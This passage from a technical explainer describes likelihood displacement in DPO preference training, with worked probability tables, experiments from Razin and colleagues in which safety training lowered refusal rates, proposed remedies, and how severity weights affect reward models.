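DPO can reduce the probability of the very answer that people chose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose a model starts by giving the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2. With β = 0.1:

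| Outcome of training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer gains | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Both answers lose | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.52 |

The last outcome has the lowest loss, even though the model now gives the chosen answer only a quarter as often. Whether this is harmful depends on what the other answers contain.

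Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training models on a single request with one-word answers. When they trained the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

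The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each word has its own list. The word's raw score comes from multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results. Take a toy model with only one number per list, where "Yes" has 2, "No" has −2 and "Never" has −3. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the number that represents the text, because this lowers the score of "Never" faster than that of "No":

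| Number for the text | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Never" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The model has learned to prefer "No" to "Never", but it now usually answers "Yes". This happens because "No" and "Never" are so similar that the difference between them points towards the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened with whole sentences when the researchers trained two chatbots with the sole aim of making them refuse dangerous requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request, and a program marked refusals as better. Since the chatbots already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the requests in its training data fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

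They then developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of two answers are. Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a cross-entropy term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but filtering the data led to higher refusal rates than adding the term did.

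Likelihood displacement differs from the cost-weight failure because DPO does lower the loss it trains on, while the weighted X-ray networks did worse on theirs. The harm comes from what DPO's loss leaves out. In this way, displacement is more like the logistic regression that lowered its cross-entropy by making more errors. Displacement can also be harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved how well models follow general instructions, which suggests that the probability often moves to answers that are just as good.

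Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as a critical issue for methods such as DPO. Many of the proposed remedies change the loss:

- In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers add a term that discourages changes in the total probability of the two answers. In the example above, it would penalise the drop from 0.6 to 0.101.
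- The method in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) limits how hard training pushes down the rejected answer, depending on the current probabilities of the pair.
- The researchers behind *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replace the usual measure of distance from the starting model with others that resist displacement.

Filtering discards comparisons between similar answers, even though these may teach finer distinctions. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) presents a method that keeps these difficult pairs and handles them differently in training. The paper reports that this method did better than two earlier changes to the loss when used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

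### Weighting comparisons by severity

A developer who thinks a dangerous answer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal might want to build that judgment into the reward model. The studies of reward models and DPO described here did not compare using severity weights during training with adjusting afterwards, either for those methods or for safety classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests and answers. The X-ray results are more directly relevant to safety classifiers, which also have to find rare cases that are harmful to miss. For reward models, the effect depends largely on how the developer applies the weights.

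One option is to give a weight of 99 to every comparison that involves a dangerous answer, whichever answer the person chose. This multiplies the whole loss for the pair by 99, so, unlike with class weights, the loss is still lowest when the reward model predicts the true share of people who choose the safe answer. The weights matter only if the model can't fit all the comparisons well. In that case, they make it fit the ones with dangerous answers more closely, as Vinciotti and Hand recommend for cases near the threshold.

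The other option is to apply the weight of 99 only when the person chose the safe answer. This works like a class weight and adds 4.6, the logarithm of 99, to the difference between the two rewards. A developer with a reliable way to identify safe answers could get the same result by adding 4.6 to their rewards after training.

Researchers could therefore repeat Autor and colleagues' experiment on reward models, using this addition as the adjustment. They would also need to train a language model on the rewards from each method, because the reward model with the lower loss might still give the language model's usual answers scores that are too close together for training to make progress.
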